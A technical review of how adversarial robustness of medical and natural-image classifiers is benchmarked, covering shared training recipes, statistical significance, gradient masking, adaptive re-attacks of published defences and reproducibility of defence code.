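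The range of perturbation budgets to test depends on how large a change an attacker could realistically make, and a team should fix that range before seeing the results. Publishing the whole curve of performance against budget lets later researchers read off the baseline at their own budget, instead of comparing a new result at 4/255 with an old one at 8/255. However, the old curve may come from a weaker attack than theirs.

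## Benchmarks that retrain every defence under one protocol

Even a complete published curve describes another study's attack on that study's classifier. A benchmark avoids this by retraining every defence on the same images and attacking them all in the same way, but it is unclear whether one training procedure suits every defence equally well.

### Five kinds of adversarial training on two kinds of image

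Dong and colleagues' 2024 survey includes a benchmark that retrains every defence under one protocol. They used 1,200 fundus photographs from the Messidor collection, which fall into four grades of diabetic retinopathy, and 2,750 dermoscopy images from the ISIC 2017 collection, which fall into three classes of skin lesion. They used each collection for a binary task and a multi-class task, and held out 240 fundus images and 750 skin images for testing.

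The benchmark compares five forms of adversarial training. PGD-AT is the original method of Mądry and colleagues, which trains on PGD examples. TRADES adds a second term to the loss on clean images:

L(f(x), y) + β · KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) )

The KL term measures how much the model's probabilities for the attacked image x′ differ from those for the clean image x, and β sets its weight. MART gives extra weight to images the model already gets wrong. MPAdvT, designed for medical images, trains on several kinds of perturbation. HAT adds exaggerated adversarial images with deliberately wrong labels to stop the model from keeping an unnecessarily wide margin around each image.

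All five defences used the same training recipe: 100 epochs (passes through the training images), PGD to generate the adversarial examples, and a learning rate that rose and fell, peaking at 0.01. The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy in per cent, first on clean images and then under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Method | Fundus, binary | Fundus, four classes | Skin, binary | Skin, three classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
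| No defence | 71.3 / 0.0 | 50.0 / 0.0 | 64.9 / 1.6 | 60.0 / 0.1 |
| PGD-AT | 58.8 / 42.1 | 46.7 / 28.3 | 61.2 / 34.8 | 52.0 / 20.9 |
| TRADES | 62.1 / 25.4 | 44.6 / 12.5 | 62.3 / 18.9 | 52.9 / 12.7 |
| MART | 55.0 / 49.2 | 42.5 / 36.7 | 61.1 / 32.3 | 49.6 / 14.0 |
| MPAdvT | 59.5 / 42.7 | 47.3 / 29.8 | 61.2 / 35.7 | 52.8 / 22.5 |
| HAT | 62.5 / 20.0 | 46.7 / 1.7 | 68.6 / 22.3 | 57.1 / 12.5 |

MART leads on both fundus tasks and MPAdvT on both skin tasks. On the three-class skin task, MART falls to third, 8.5 points behind MPAdvT. The ranking changes even though the network, recipe, attack and budget are the same throughout, so anyone who used the fundus results as a baseline for skin images would have picked the wrong defence as the best.

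The ranking of defences also depends on the perturbation budget. On the binary fundus task at 1/255, MPAdvT comes first with 58.7% and MART last with 54.6%. On the binary skin task, HAT leads at 1/255 with 63.2% but comes fourth at 8/255. Dong and colleagues took their settings from RobustBench, the leaderboard for natural images, where 8/255 is the usual budget. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack at 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors catch almost all of the images it produces. Undefended medical classifiers already fail at 1/255, so an attacker has little reason to use 8/255. A hospital worried about nearly invisible changes might prefer HAT for the binary skin task, despite its fourth place at 8/255.

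Only the four-class fundus task has enough classes for every component of AutoAttack. Even on that task, the CW attack was slightly stronger than AutoAttack against MART and PGD-AT. It cut their accuracy to 36.3% and 27.9% respectively, in each case one fewer correctly classified image than under AutoAttack.

### Counting the images behind the percentages

With 240 test images, each image accounts for 0.42 percentage points. MPAdvT's lead over PGD-AT on the binary fundus task (42.7% against 42.1%) is therefore less than two images. PGD-AT's score corresponds to 101 of the 240 images, but MPAdvT's matches no whole number of images, since 102 would give 42.5% and 103 would give 42.9%.

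Only about a quarter of percentages with one decimal place correspond to a whole number of images out of 240, so the benchmark's figures can be checked against the test set size. On fundus images, 30 of the 32 AutoAttack figures for PGD-AT, TRADES, MART and HAT fit a whole number of images, but only one of MPAdvT's eight does. On skin images, with a test set of 750, all 32 figures for those four methods fit, but three of MPAdvT's eight don't.

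MPAdvT's figures may be averages over repeated runs, which could explain the mismatch. Its clean accuracy of 59.5% on the binary fundus task could be an average of four runs, but not of two or three. However, Dong and colleagues mention no repeated runs in their settings, and a different test set could also explain the mismatch. Averaging would not explain PGD-AT's two exceptions, 55.2% and 52.3%. If only one method's results are averages, the comparison is uneven, because chance variation between training runs affects the other four methods' results more.

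Some leads are much stronger evidence of a real difference than others. For a rough paired test, suppose one defence is right on k more images than another, and exactly one of the two is right on D images. The lead is significant at the 5% level when k/√D is more than 1.96.

| Comparison under AutoAttack at 8/255 | Lead in images | Significant if the two disagree on at most |
|---|---|---|
| MART over PGD-AT, fundus, binary | 17 of 240 | 75 images |
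| MART over PGD-AT, fundus, four classes | 20 of 240 | 104 images |
| MPAdvT over PGD-AT, skin, binary | 7 of 750 | 12 images |
| MPAdvT over PGD-AT, skin, three classes | 12 of 750 | 37 images |
| MPAdvT over MART, skin, three classes | 64 of 750 | any number |

MPAdvT's first place on the binary skin task is weak evidence that it beats plain PGD-AT, because two separately trained networks would almost certainly disagree on more than 12 out of 750 skin images. Its advantage over MART on three classes is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of test images, but another training run could still change the order.

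### A rival that ignores the image

High robust accuracy means little if a classifier that always gives the same answer could match it. Messidor contains 546 images with no retinopathy and 153, 247 and 254 images in the three grades of disease. A classifier that always answered "no retinopathy" would therefore be right on 45.5% of the images. On a random test set of 240, its accuracy would usually be between 40% and 51%.

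MART's clean accuracy on the four-class task is 42.5%, slightly worse than that constant answer. On the binary task it is 55.0%, or 132 of 240 images. If the binary task is to separate healthy eyes from those with any retinopathy, always answering "retinopathy" would be right on 54.5% of the collection, or about 131 of the 240. If the task instead groups the two lower grades against the two higher ones, always giving the most common answer would be right 58.3% of the time, which is better than MART. Either way, MART's clean accuracy is not good evidence that it learned to recognise the disease.

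Giving every image the same label would keep its expected accuracy under attack, 45.5% on four classes and at least 54.5% on two. That is better than every defended ResNet-18 under AutoAttack at 8/255, including MART. On the binary task, MART got only 14 fewer images right under attack, which could mean it is robust or that it gives most images the same label. Its balanced accuracy, or a table of its answers for each grade, would show which. The skin results need the same check. About two thirds of the ISIC 2017 images show benign moles, but even the undefended ResNet-18 was right on only 60.0% of clean images in the three-class task.

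### The same methods on two other networks

Dong and colleagues repeated the multi-class tests with Wide-ResNet-28-10, a much larger network, and MobileNetV2, a small one designed for mobile devices. The table gives accuracy in per cent under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Method | Fundus: ResNet-18 | Fundus: Wide-ResNet | Fundus: MobileNetV2 | Skin: ResNet-18 | Skin: Wide-ResNet | Skin: MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
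| PGD-AT | 28.3 | 41.5 | 24.2 | 20.9 | 31.8 | 23.2 |
| TRADES | 12.5 | 42.8 | 25.0 | 12.7 | 32.3 | 23.7 |
| MART | 36.7 | 40.3 | 26.8 | 14.0 | 33.8 | 25.3 |
| MPAdvT | 29.8 | 43.7 | 27.0 | 22.5 | 34.0 | 25.5 |
| HAT | 1.7 | 43.9 | 27.5 | 12.5 | 34.7 | 27.3 |

HAT ranks last with ResNet-18 on both kinds of image and first with the other two networks. On fundus images, MART ranks first with ResNet-18 but last with Wide-ResNet. The gap between the best and worst defences shrinks from 35 points to less than 4, and with Wide-ResNet, HAT leads MPAdvT by the equivalent of about half an image.

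Dong and colleagues conclude that robustness correlates strongly with network capacity. Wide-ResNet does beat MobileNetV2 in every comparison, but ResNet-18 is an exception. It has several times as many weights as MobileNetV2, yet all five methods do better with MobileNetV2 on skin images. Also, none of the five Wide-ResNet figures on fundus images corresponds to a whole number of images out of 240. The results for the two additional networks may therefore come from a somewhat different procedure, in which case the change of network is not the only reason the ranking changed.

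HAT's fundus score of 1.7% is particularly suspicious because the method has worked well on a similar small network. RobustBench lists HAT at 57.1% on CIFAR-10 using PreActResNet-18, a close relative of ResNet-18, trained with a million synthetic images. That is higher than TRADES (53.1%) and MART (56.3%), whose entries both use larger networks. The low fundus score could be due to a poor match between HAT and the training recipe, or to the small number of training images, rather than a general weakness of the method.

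### Chest X-rays

On chest X-rays, the strength of the training attack mattered more than the choice of method. Dong and colleagues trained PGD-AT and MPAdvT to label 14 diseases on 8,000 images from ChestX-ray14 and measured AUC. After training at 8/255, PGD-AT scored 0.355 and MPAdvT scored 0.349 under a PGD attack at 8/255. After training at 4/255, they scored 0.304 and 0.296 under the same attack. Changing the method changed the AUC by less than 0.01, while changing the training budget changed it by about 0.05. Training at 4/255 gave higher AUCs on clean images, at 0.736 and 0.723 against 0.714 and 0.702. Under the strongest attack, a new method trained at 8/255 could easily beat a baseline trained at 4/255 without being a better defence.

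The ranking of methods was more stable when only the test collection changed. In another experiment, Dong and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP model, which learns from images together with text, on MIMIC X-rays with three adversarial methods, then tested it on three collections not used to train it. Under PGD, FARE ranked first, PMG-FT second and TeCoA third on all three. But all three collections contain chest X-rays, and the largest gap between first and last was 0.022.

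An earlier comparison shows that retraining is not enough if the attacks differ. In *A Thorough Comparison Study on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rao, Cao and colleagues (2020) compared three defences of a DenseNet-121 on six CheXpert labels: adversarial training at 4/255; pixel deflection, which swaps randomly chosen pixels with neighbours and then smooths the image; and their own combination of the two. They report that adversarial training was best up to ε = 0.03 and their combination was best above that.

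Rao and colleagues tested adversarial training against a harder attack than they used for pixel deflection and the combination. They attacked the adversarially trained network with examples made on that network itself, but used examples made on the undefended DenseNet-121 for the other two defences. At 4/255, the adversarially trained network had an AUC of 0.807 under PGD examples made on itself, but 0.853 under examples made on the undefended network. The combination's advantage at larger budgets could therefore come partly or wholly from the easier attack.

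On the same transferred examples at 4/255, adversarial training had an AUC of 0.853 and pixel deflection had 0.688. Most of that gap was present without any attack, because pixel deflection lowered the clean AUC from 0.878 to 0.703. The attack reduced pixel deflection's AUC by only another 0.015, and adversarial training's by 0.023. These figures don't measure how either defence would perform against an attacker who knew about the pixel deflection.

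### Five architectures and one defence

A benchmark can also keep the defence fixed and change the network. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, Neethunath, Gladston Raj and Pradeepan (2025) applied PGD-based adversarial training to five architectures that classified skin lesions as benign or malignant. They trained with a perturbation budget of 2/255 and tested on 660 images with a budget of 4/255. Their version of AutoAttack used only self-adjusting PGD with the cross-entropy loss, followed by Square Attack, so their results are not directly comparable with results from the full AutoAttack suite.

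| Network after adversarial training | Clean accuracy | Clean AUC | FGSM | PGD | Their AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 82.3% | 0.92 | 81.2% | 78.6% | 73.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 70.2% | 0.67 | 85.6% | 64.7% | 47.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 60.2% | 0.45 | 82.7% | 66.2% | 27.9% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 46.5% | 0.39 | 80.8% | 46.1% | 7.4% |
| MobileNetV2 | 70.2% | 0.89 | 66.4% | 19.9% | 0.2% |

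Neethunath and colleagues conclude that ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers, has an architectural advantage. Its 27-point lead is far too large to be due to chance in which images were tested. But three of the other four networks were 15 to 34 points more accurate under FGSM than on clean images, even though FGSM is an attack meant to lower accuracy. After training against attacks, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B2 also had AUCs below 0.5 on clean images, so they tended to score benign lesions as more suspicious than malignant ones. Both had AUCs above 0.95 before that training.

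These networks seem to have trained badly. One possible cause is *batch normalisation*, which rescales the signals inside a network using averages collected during training. If the averages come from attacked images, they may not suit clean ones. The four weaker networks all use batch normalisation, whereas ConvNeXt normalises each image separately. This explanation is an inference from the printed numbers, and recomputing the averages on clean images could test it.

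The shared settings may also have favoured ConvNeXt. To keep the comparison fair, Neethunath and colleagues trained every network with the Adam optimiser and the same learning rate. ConvNeXt networks were originally trained with AdamW, a close relative of Adam, and ResNets with a different optimiser. They ran each network only once, which they acknowledge as a limitation, so it is impossible to tell whether the ranking reflects the architectures or how well the shared settings suited them.

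### Early stopping and weight decay

By 2021, research on natural photographs had shown how much the training recipe can matter. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, tracked robust accuracy throughout adversarial training. It kept rising on the training images, but on test images it peaked soon after the first large cut in the learning rate and then fell, so the final model was less robust than an earlier one. They found that stopping ordinary PGD training near this peak could match the gains of almost all the newer methods of the time.

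The RobustBench entries fit that finding. The original PGD-trained model of Mądry and colleagues has 44.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, the TRADES model 53.1%, and the early-stopped PGD model of Rice and colleagues 53.4%. The last model uses a wider network than the other two, so early stopping may not account for the whole improvement. Still, anyone who compared TRADES only with the original PGD model would have credited the new loss with a nine-point gain that a better-trained baseline could also achieve.

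Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, looked at settings that papers often treated as minor. The most important was *weight decay*, which pulls a network's weights towards zero during training. Published studies used slightly different values, such as 0.0002 and 0.0005. Pang and colleagues found that such a difference could change robust accuracy by more than 7 points, which can exceed the gain a paper claims for its method.

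Overfitting may be a greater danger in medical imaging, where training sets are smaller. The Messidor benchmark has 960 training images, compared with 50,000 in CIFAR-10. Dong and colleagues trained every method for 100 epochs, and the settings they list include neither weight decay nor early stopping. If HAT's robust accuracy peaked early and MART's peaked late, a fixed number of epochs would favour MART. Plotting robust accuracy on held-out images after each epoch would show whether that happened.

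### What RobustBench holds constant

RobustBench doesn't retrain the models it lists. In April 2026, its CIFAR-10 list for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 contained 98 defended models, none dated later than 2024. The best had 73.7% robust accuracy, compared with 65.9% for the leader in 2020.

Much of the difference between RobustBench entries comes from data and network size. The leader trained on 300 million additional synthetic images. *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* has one entry at 67.7% with 20 million synthetic images and another at 57.1% with none. Both use the same loss function, but their networks also differ. RobustBench is therefore good evidence about which trained model best withstands AutoAttack, but much weaker evidence about which training method is best.

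RobustBench's standard attack, AutoAttack, can also overestimate a defence's robustness. MeanSparse, a model that suppresses small variations in its internal signals, scored 75.3% under AutoAttack, which would put it first, but a stronger evaluation reduced that to 73.1%. Although RobustBench lists both scores, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) repeats the 75.3% without the correction and calls MeanSparse the most robust model.

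*VanillaBench* adds a useful comparison with undefended models. Across 96 defended CIFAR-10 models, Bunzel found that clean accuracy was on average 7.6 points below that of an undefended network of the same or a similar architecture. For 55 of the 96, he used a similar architecture because he had no figure for the exact one. The benchmark by Dong and colleagues includes an undefended ResNet-18 for direct comparison. On the binary fundus task, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by between 9 and 16 points, with the largest drop for MART.

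RobustBench's organisers consider adaptive evaluations valuable but too slow and too varied to standardise. They restrict which defences they accept so that one standard attack stays reliable. Randomised classifiers, for example, need a different test. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) propose such a classifier in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* and report 76.6% on CIFAR-10, averaged over five training runs. This is higher than any figure on the leaderboard, but they used a version of AutoAttack for random models and cite the RobustBench results only as context. Their main comparison is with other random defences tested with that same version, the best of which had 71.3%.

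### One recipe or separate tuning

A shared training recipe prevents researchers from tuning their own method for weeks while running the baselines with default settings. It also takes little compute and shows which method works best for somebody who will use these settings. HAT's 1.7% on fundus images is a fair result for that purpose, but it does not show how well HAT could do if it were tuned.

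Write R(D, h) for the robust accuracy of defence D with training settings h, with all other conditions fixed. A shared recipe h₀ compares R(A, h₀) with R(B, h₀). Separate tuning compares the best that each can reach:

max over h of R(A, h) − max over h of R(B, h)

The two comparisons can disagree, as in this invented example with two defences and two values of weight decay.

| Weight decay | Defence A | Defence B |
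|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 44% | 47% |
| 0.0005 | 51% | 49% |

B leads by 3 points when both defences use a value of 0.0002, but A leads by 2 when both use 0.0005 or when each is tuned separately. If A's designers tune A but run B at 0.0002, they will report a lead of 4 points, twice the lead when both are tuned. A shared recipe would avoid that exaggeration, but if the shared value were 0.0002, the weaker defence would rank first.

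Defences can't all be trained with exactly the same recipe, because some have settings that others lack. TRADES, for example, needs a value for β, which has no counterpart in PGD-AT. A β that worked for ten classes of small photographs may be wrong for two grades of retinopathy, so the benchmark's designers must decide whether to keep it or change it.

Giving every method the same number of tuning attempts is fairer in principle, but tuning requires a separate validation set, and small medical datasets have few images to spare. If a team set aside 120 of the 960 Messidor training images for validation, an accuracy near 50% would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way. Choosing between settings that differ by 2 points would then depend largely on chance. Cross-validation, which uses each image for validation in turn, would reduce the error but require a separate training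 run for each fold.

Tuning each defence and repeating runs with different seeds quickly increases the amount of training required. For their fundus and skin results, Dong and colleagues adversarially trained 40 models, using five methods on four tasks with ResNet-18 and on two tasks with each of two other networks. Trying ten settings per model would take 400 training runs, and repeating each winning setting four more times to measure variation between seeds would bring the total to 560. Testing also takes time. On the Messidor images, AutoAttack took 739 seconds and PGD took 23, so a team could save time by tuning with PGD and using AutoAttack only on the final models.

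A compromise that takes less work is to run the shared recipe for every method and tune further only where a result looks implausible. HAT would qualify, since it scored 1.7% with one network and 43.9% with another. The team must apply this rule to every method, because investigating only its own defence's poor results would bring back the bias that the shared recipe was meant to remove.

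## Re-attacking and rebuilding published defences

A benchmark that retrains every defence usually also attacks them all in the same way, but the same attack can be a strong test of one defence and a very weak test of another. The usual cause is *gradient masking*, in which a defence makes the gradient vanish or point in a useless direction, for example by rounding its inputs. PGD then finds few adversarial examples, although another method would find many.

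Let W(D) be the accuracy of defence D under the worst changes that the budget permits, and g(D) the extra accuracy that remains because the attack missed some of those changes. The measured robust accuracy is W(D) + g(D), so the measured lead of defence A over defence B is

[W(A) − W(B)] + [g(A) − g(B)]

Using the same attack on both defences doesn't make g(A) equal to g(B). Croce and Hein's published results for three CIFAR-10 models, all at 8/255, show how large the difference can be. One model is the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. The other two come from 2020 papers, one by Zhang and Xu and the other by Pang, Xu and others.

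| Model | Clean accuracy | Self-adjusting PGD, cross-entropy loss | All four attacks in AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.0% |
| Zhang and Xu | 90.3% | 71.4% | 36.5% |
| Pang, Xu and others | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% |

PGD alone ranks the three models in the reverse order from AutoAttack. The model that appears almost unaffected by PGD has no robustness at this budget.

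No fixed attack can avoid the problem. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, state as an informal theorem that for any attack, somebody can build a weak defence that stops it. A team may therefore need a different attack for each defence to test two defences equally hard. A workable rule is to run the same attacks on both defences, add at least one designed for each, and count an image as correct only if the defence classifies it correctly under every attack run against that defence. For a defence without randomness, an extra attack can only reduce g, and it can't make the defence look weaker than it is.

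Even a thorough attack gives only an upper limit on W, since a failed search doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists. A few defences come with a proof that gives a lower limit. Croce and Hein tested one such model on handwritten digits. The proof guarantees an accuracy of at least 93.32%, and accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so W lies between the two. Most defences have no useful lower limit, so readers have to judge how large g might be from the quality of the attack.

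### The re-evaluations of 2020

Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 models that had no random components. All but one scored lower than reported (their introduction mentions two exceptions, but the detailed results show one). Thirteen scored more than 10 points lower, including eight that scored more than 30 points lower. Croce and Hein also obtained nine results for randomised defences, all below the published figures and seven of them by more than 10 points.

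These corrections changed rankings as well as scores. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 16 models had a higher published robust accuracy than the model of Mądry and colleagues. Under AutoAttack, seven of the 16 scored below it, so a comparison that copied the published figures would have ranked those seven wrongly against it. Some of the original papers used only part of the test set, which could explain small differences, but six of the seven models fell by more than 11 points.

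Tramèr and colleagues studied 13 defences from three leading machine-learning conferences and designed an attack for each. They chose defences that illustrated different ideas, not a random sample, but they reported every case they chose. Nearly all the original papers had included an adaptive attack, yet the team still weakened all 13 defences, and the designers of 12 confirmed the results. The table lists six of them, all tested on CIFAR-10.

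| Defence | Budget (ε) | Accuracy in the original evaluation | Accuracy after the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all (keeps only the largest signals in each layer), with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes across several networks | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble trained to give diverse answers | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference (blends the input with other images) | 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% |
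| ME-Net (deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image), with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50% | 32% |
| One adversarially trained detector per class | 8/255 | 55% | 37% |

Some defences kept accuracy above zero, and this should be compared with the accuracy of the same network without the defence. The network used with Mixup inference already had 42.5% without the blending, so the defence added little or nothing. ME-Net kept 32%, but the same architecture reaches over 40% with adversarial training alone. ME-Net therefore made the network less robust under a stronger attack, although it appeared to improve on adversarial training in the original figures. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the attack used in training was too weak to produce useful examples.

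AutoAttack does not replace a tailored attack. In Croce and Hein's test, AutoAttack reduced the k-winners-take-all network's accuracy to 18.5%, far below the 52.4% they list as its published figure, but the tailored attack reduced it to almost zero. In a table where every defence faces only AutoAttack, that network would appear 18.5 points more robust than a defence that AutoAttack breaks completely.

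The original papers contained a few signs that their tests were weak. For Mixup inference, the designers' adaptive attack cut accuracy to 57%, only slightly lower than the 63% under an attack that ignored the defence, although knowing the defence should help an attacker considerably. For the diverse ensemble, the designers had run PGD for only ten steps. Larger steps alone cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running the attack for longer cut it to 10%. By contrast, when Tramèr and colleagues doubled the steps and added restarts in their final attack on the per-class detectors, accuracy fell by only one more point, which is reasonable evidence that further attacks would not have lowered it much.

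*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) traces the same pattern from ten detectors broken in 2017, through seven of nine defences at a 2018 conference that relied on masked gradients, to the 13 above. It describes adversarial training as one of the few approaches to have survived, although it lowers clean accuracy and does not protect against other kinds of perturbation. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature synthesis, points to newer cases in which incorrect gradients made diffusion purification, which cleans images with a generative model, look stronger than it was. The synthesis also contains a copying error, crediting AutoAttack with lowering the accuracy of more than 50 models by more than 10 points.

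The problem extends beyond misclassification. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) examines defences meant to stop attackers from reconstructing a model's training data. Researchers had tested these defences with fixed attacks, even though the defences change the gradients that the attacks use. Attacks with simple adaptations recovered substantially more private information.

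### Five medical defences against an informed attacker

Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022), in *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*, carried out this kind of test on five defences published between 2019 and 2021. They refer to them by short names:

- MGM is a detector that models the normal range of a network's internal signals and flags images outside it.
- GMM combines adversarial training with a similar detector that has a separate range for each class.
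- Ensemble averages the answers of several adversarially trained networks.
- Denoiser builds a denoising autoencoder into the classifier.
- RBF adds layers based on radial basis functions, which respond most strongly to inputs near a learned centre.

Levy and colleagues rebuilt each defence, attacked it as its designers had, and then used an attack that took the defence into account. They kept the designers' perturbation budgets. The table gives accuracy in per cent, except in the last two rows, which give the Dice overlap score multiplied by 100.

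| Defence and images | Clean | No defence, original attack | Defence, original attack | Defence, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGM, chest X-rays with 14 labels | 95.2 | 0 | 90.4 | 4 |
| Ensemble, lung CT | 84.7 | 0 | 80.4 | 0 |
| Denoiser, pneumonia X-rays | 85.5 | 30.1 | 43.2 | 3 |
| RBF, chest X-rays with two classes | 84.6 | 62.3 | 50 | 22.9 |
| GMM, pneumonia X-rays | 79.5 | 0 | 45.4 | 19.4 |
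| GMM, retinal OCT | 99 | 0 | 52.1 | 14.1 |
| RBF, brain MRI outlines | 82.9 | 23.9 | 39.8 | 18.5 |
| RBF, skin lesion outlines | 77.6 | 43.9 | 83.3 | 22.1 |

The new attacks lowered classification accuracy by 50 points on average. The text gives an average fall of 30 points for outlining, but the two printed results fall by 21 and 61 points, an average of 41.

On the pneumonia X-rays, GMM and Denoiser score about the same under the original attacks, at 45.4% and 43.2%. Under the new attacks, GMM falls to 19.4% and Denoiser to 3%, even though the attacker had less information about Denoiser. GMM's figure combines its detector and classifier, so it doesn't measure quite the same thing as Denoiser's. Still, a comparison based on the original attacks would not have shown this difference.

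Levy and colleagues conclude that the defences provide no security. The figures support this for MGM, Ensemble and Denoiser. GMM kept 14 to 19 points where the undefended network had none, which is some protection but far too little for clinical use. The RBF results are harder to judge because the undefended networks were tested only against the original attack. If the new attack would have reduced them to zero, RBF still helps a little.

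Two of the RBF results also look odd. Under the designers' own attack, the network did worse on the two-class X-rays with the defence than without it. On skin lesions, the defended network scored higher under attack (83.3) than on clean images (77.6), so the original attack was probably not working properly. A faulty reconstruction could also explain the results, because Levy and colleagues could not obtain the designers' code and substituted a ResNet-34 after the published architecture performed poorly. Croce and Hein had already found separate evidence against RBF. When they tested it on handwritten digits, using either the designers' model or their code, accuracy fell from a reported 64.25% to zero.

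For MGM, Levy and colleagues also report the detector's AUC, which fell from 0.97 to 0. An AUC of zero means that the detector scored every attacked image as more normal than every clean one. A defender might then flag images that score as *too* normal. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends a fresh adaptive attack after any such change, and compares this final attack to evaluating a model on test data. The MGM result applies to the detector as published, so it would be unfair to report it as the score of a modified version.

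The 2024 workshop version, *The Security of Deep Learning Defenses in Medical Imaging*, sensibly describes the research as a qualitative study. The experiments show that an informed attacker can defeat these defences, but the table is a poor ranking of the five because the images, metrics and attacker knowledge differ.

### What an attacker in a hospital would know

A common objection to such results is that nobody attacking a hospital would have the classifier's weights and the details of its defence. Levy and colleagues answer that medical networks are usually part of commercial products, so an attacker could buy the product and extract the network. They cite published extraction methods but do not test them on a medical product.

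The Denoiser result is a stronger answer. The Denoiser's designers had claimed protection only against attackers with limited knowledge, so Levy and colleagues worked without the weights of the network they were attacking. They trained substitute networks with the same defence built in, created attacks on those, and used them against the target. Accuracy still fell to 3%. The attacker did need to know the defence's design and have suitable training images, but a published paper and a public dataset can supply both. An attacker who knew nothing about the defence might do no better than the original attack, which left accuracy at 43%.

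The reply is stronger as a point about hospital security. Levy and colleagues themselves advise hospitals to secure their imaging networks before buying detectors of adversarial examples, and they also recommend digital signatures. The scanner signs each image file, and every workstation checks the signature before analysing the image, which exposes any change made to the pixels after signing. With these measures in place, few outsiders could get an altered image to the classifier, whichever defence it used. A signature would not help if somebody altered the image before the scanner signed it.

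It is still more useful to compare two defences against an attacker who has full knowledge of both, because a defence that does well only while its design is secret may lose its lead when the paper appears. If a team considers a less informed attacker more realistic, it can report that result as well, provided the attacker knows as much about one defence as the other. But Tramèr and colleagues found that even the best transferred attacks typically succeed less than half of the time, so surviving one is limited evidence of robustness.

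### Finding code that still runs

Re-attacking a defence requires a working copy. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gives the best available indication of how hard it is to get one. To build a large set of defences for testing AI agents that write attacks, the team started with more than 600,000 preprints from the previous ten years. Automatic filters reduced these to 1,652 papers that might propose a defence. The team removed papers without a link to code, then selected by hand 211 that certainly proposed a defence and differed enough from each other. They could get the defences from only 46 of these papers (22%) to run.

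The 211 papers don't measure how many researchers release code, because the 1,652 included false positives and the team deliberately left out many similar forms of adversarial training. The 22% is more informative, but the team spent only a few hours on each defence, and a determined team might get more of them to run. Most failures came from outdated software libraries or missing instructions for installation and training. Carlini and colleagues stress that such a failure doesn't mean the paper was wrong. Code that runs may still not reproduce the published accuracy, and the team warns that it may have used simplified versions or poor settings for some defences.

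Old code can also make a defence look stronger. Sixteen of the 51 implementations in the benchmark used the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, and none of the agents broke any of the 16. The agents kept calling functions that the old version doesn't have. The agent that did best on the published code used a model from early 2025. It could get only 31 of the 51 implementations into a form it could query properly, and it broke 11. On average the defences kept 63.5% accuracy against this agent, compared with 85.8% on unaltered images. AI models have improved greatly since then, so the success rate is out of date. But when a human team gives up on an old library, the defence also keeps its published robust accuracy without having been tested.

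No survey seems to have counted how many medical defences come with code, trained weights and data splits, but individual cases show what can be missing. Ensemble used a private collection of CT slices chosen by a radiologist, so Levy and colleagues used nodules from LUNA16, a public lung CT collection. The original architecture performed poorly on these even without an attack, so they replaced it with a ResNet-20. Their result is therefore better evidence about averaging several networks than about the published system. They also wrote to RBF's designers several times and received no response.

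Access was better for the non-medical defences that Tramèr and colleagues chose, since every team had released its code or supplied it on request. But they did not test one adversarially trained version of ME-Net, because training it would have taken about ten years of processor time and nobody could provide the trained model. Croce and Hein report that several researchers did not reply or had no model or code to share.

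A published defence is also harder to compare against when its data split is missing. The X-rays in ChestX-ray14 come from only about 30,000 patients, so many patients appear more than once. If a team downloads a defence's weights without knowing which patients were in the training set, a new test set drawn at random will probably include X-rays the network was trained on, or others from the same patients. The baseline will then score too high. If the team instead retrains the defence on its own split, the result may differ from the published one just because the test images differ. A list of image identifiers would prevent both problems without revealing any private data.

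### How a careless re-run flatters the new defence

Once the code runs, the researchers still have to tune it, and they have less reason to do this well for the baseline than for their own defence. Let t(B) be the accuracy that the baseline loses through poor reconstruction or tuning. If the new defence A loses nothing in this way, its measured lead is

[W(A) − W(B)] + t(B) + [g(A) − g(B)]

In an invented example, defences A and B would both have 45% accuracy under the worst permitted changes if trained properly. The team trains B badly, which lowers its accuracy by 6 points. Its attacks are also too weak, so they overstate A's accuracy by 5 points and B's by 1. The team then reports 50% for A and 40% for B, a 10-point lead for A, although A is no better than a properly trained B.

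Careless tuning of the baseline and of the attack can therefore both exaggerate a new defence's lead. For example, the diverse ensemble's accuracy was 48% under its designers' ten-step attack but 10% under a longer attack with larger steps. A team that used the short attack on its own ensemble and the long one on an equally weak baseline could have reported a lead of 38 points. Cinà and colleagues list uneven computing budgets among the common causes of biased robustness tests.

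A large gap between a baseline's published and re-run results may arise because the new images are harder or the new attack is stronger. A reader can't distinguish these explanations from poor tuning using the final table alone, so the gap doesn't prove bad faith or even a mistake.

### Recovering the printed result first

The remedy is to run the baseline twice. The team first repeats the original experiment with the same images, network, preprocessing, attack and budget, and checks whether it gets the published result. It runs the same code under the new study's conditions only after this check. It reports both results next to the published one, as in this invented example.

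| Defence | Conditions | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline B, printed | Original | 70% |
| Baseline B, rebuilt | Original | 68% |
| Baseline B, rebuilt | New | 55% |
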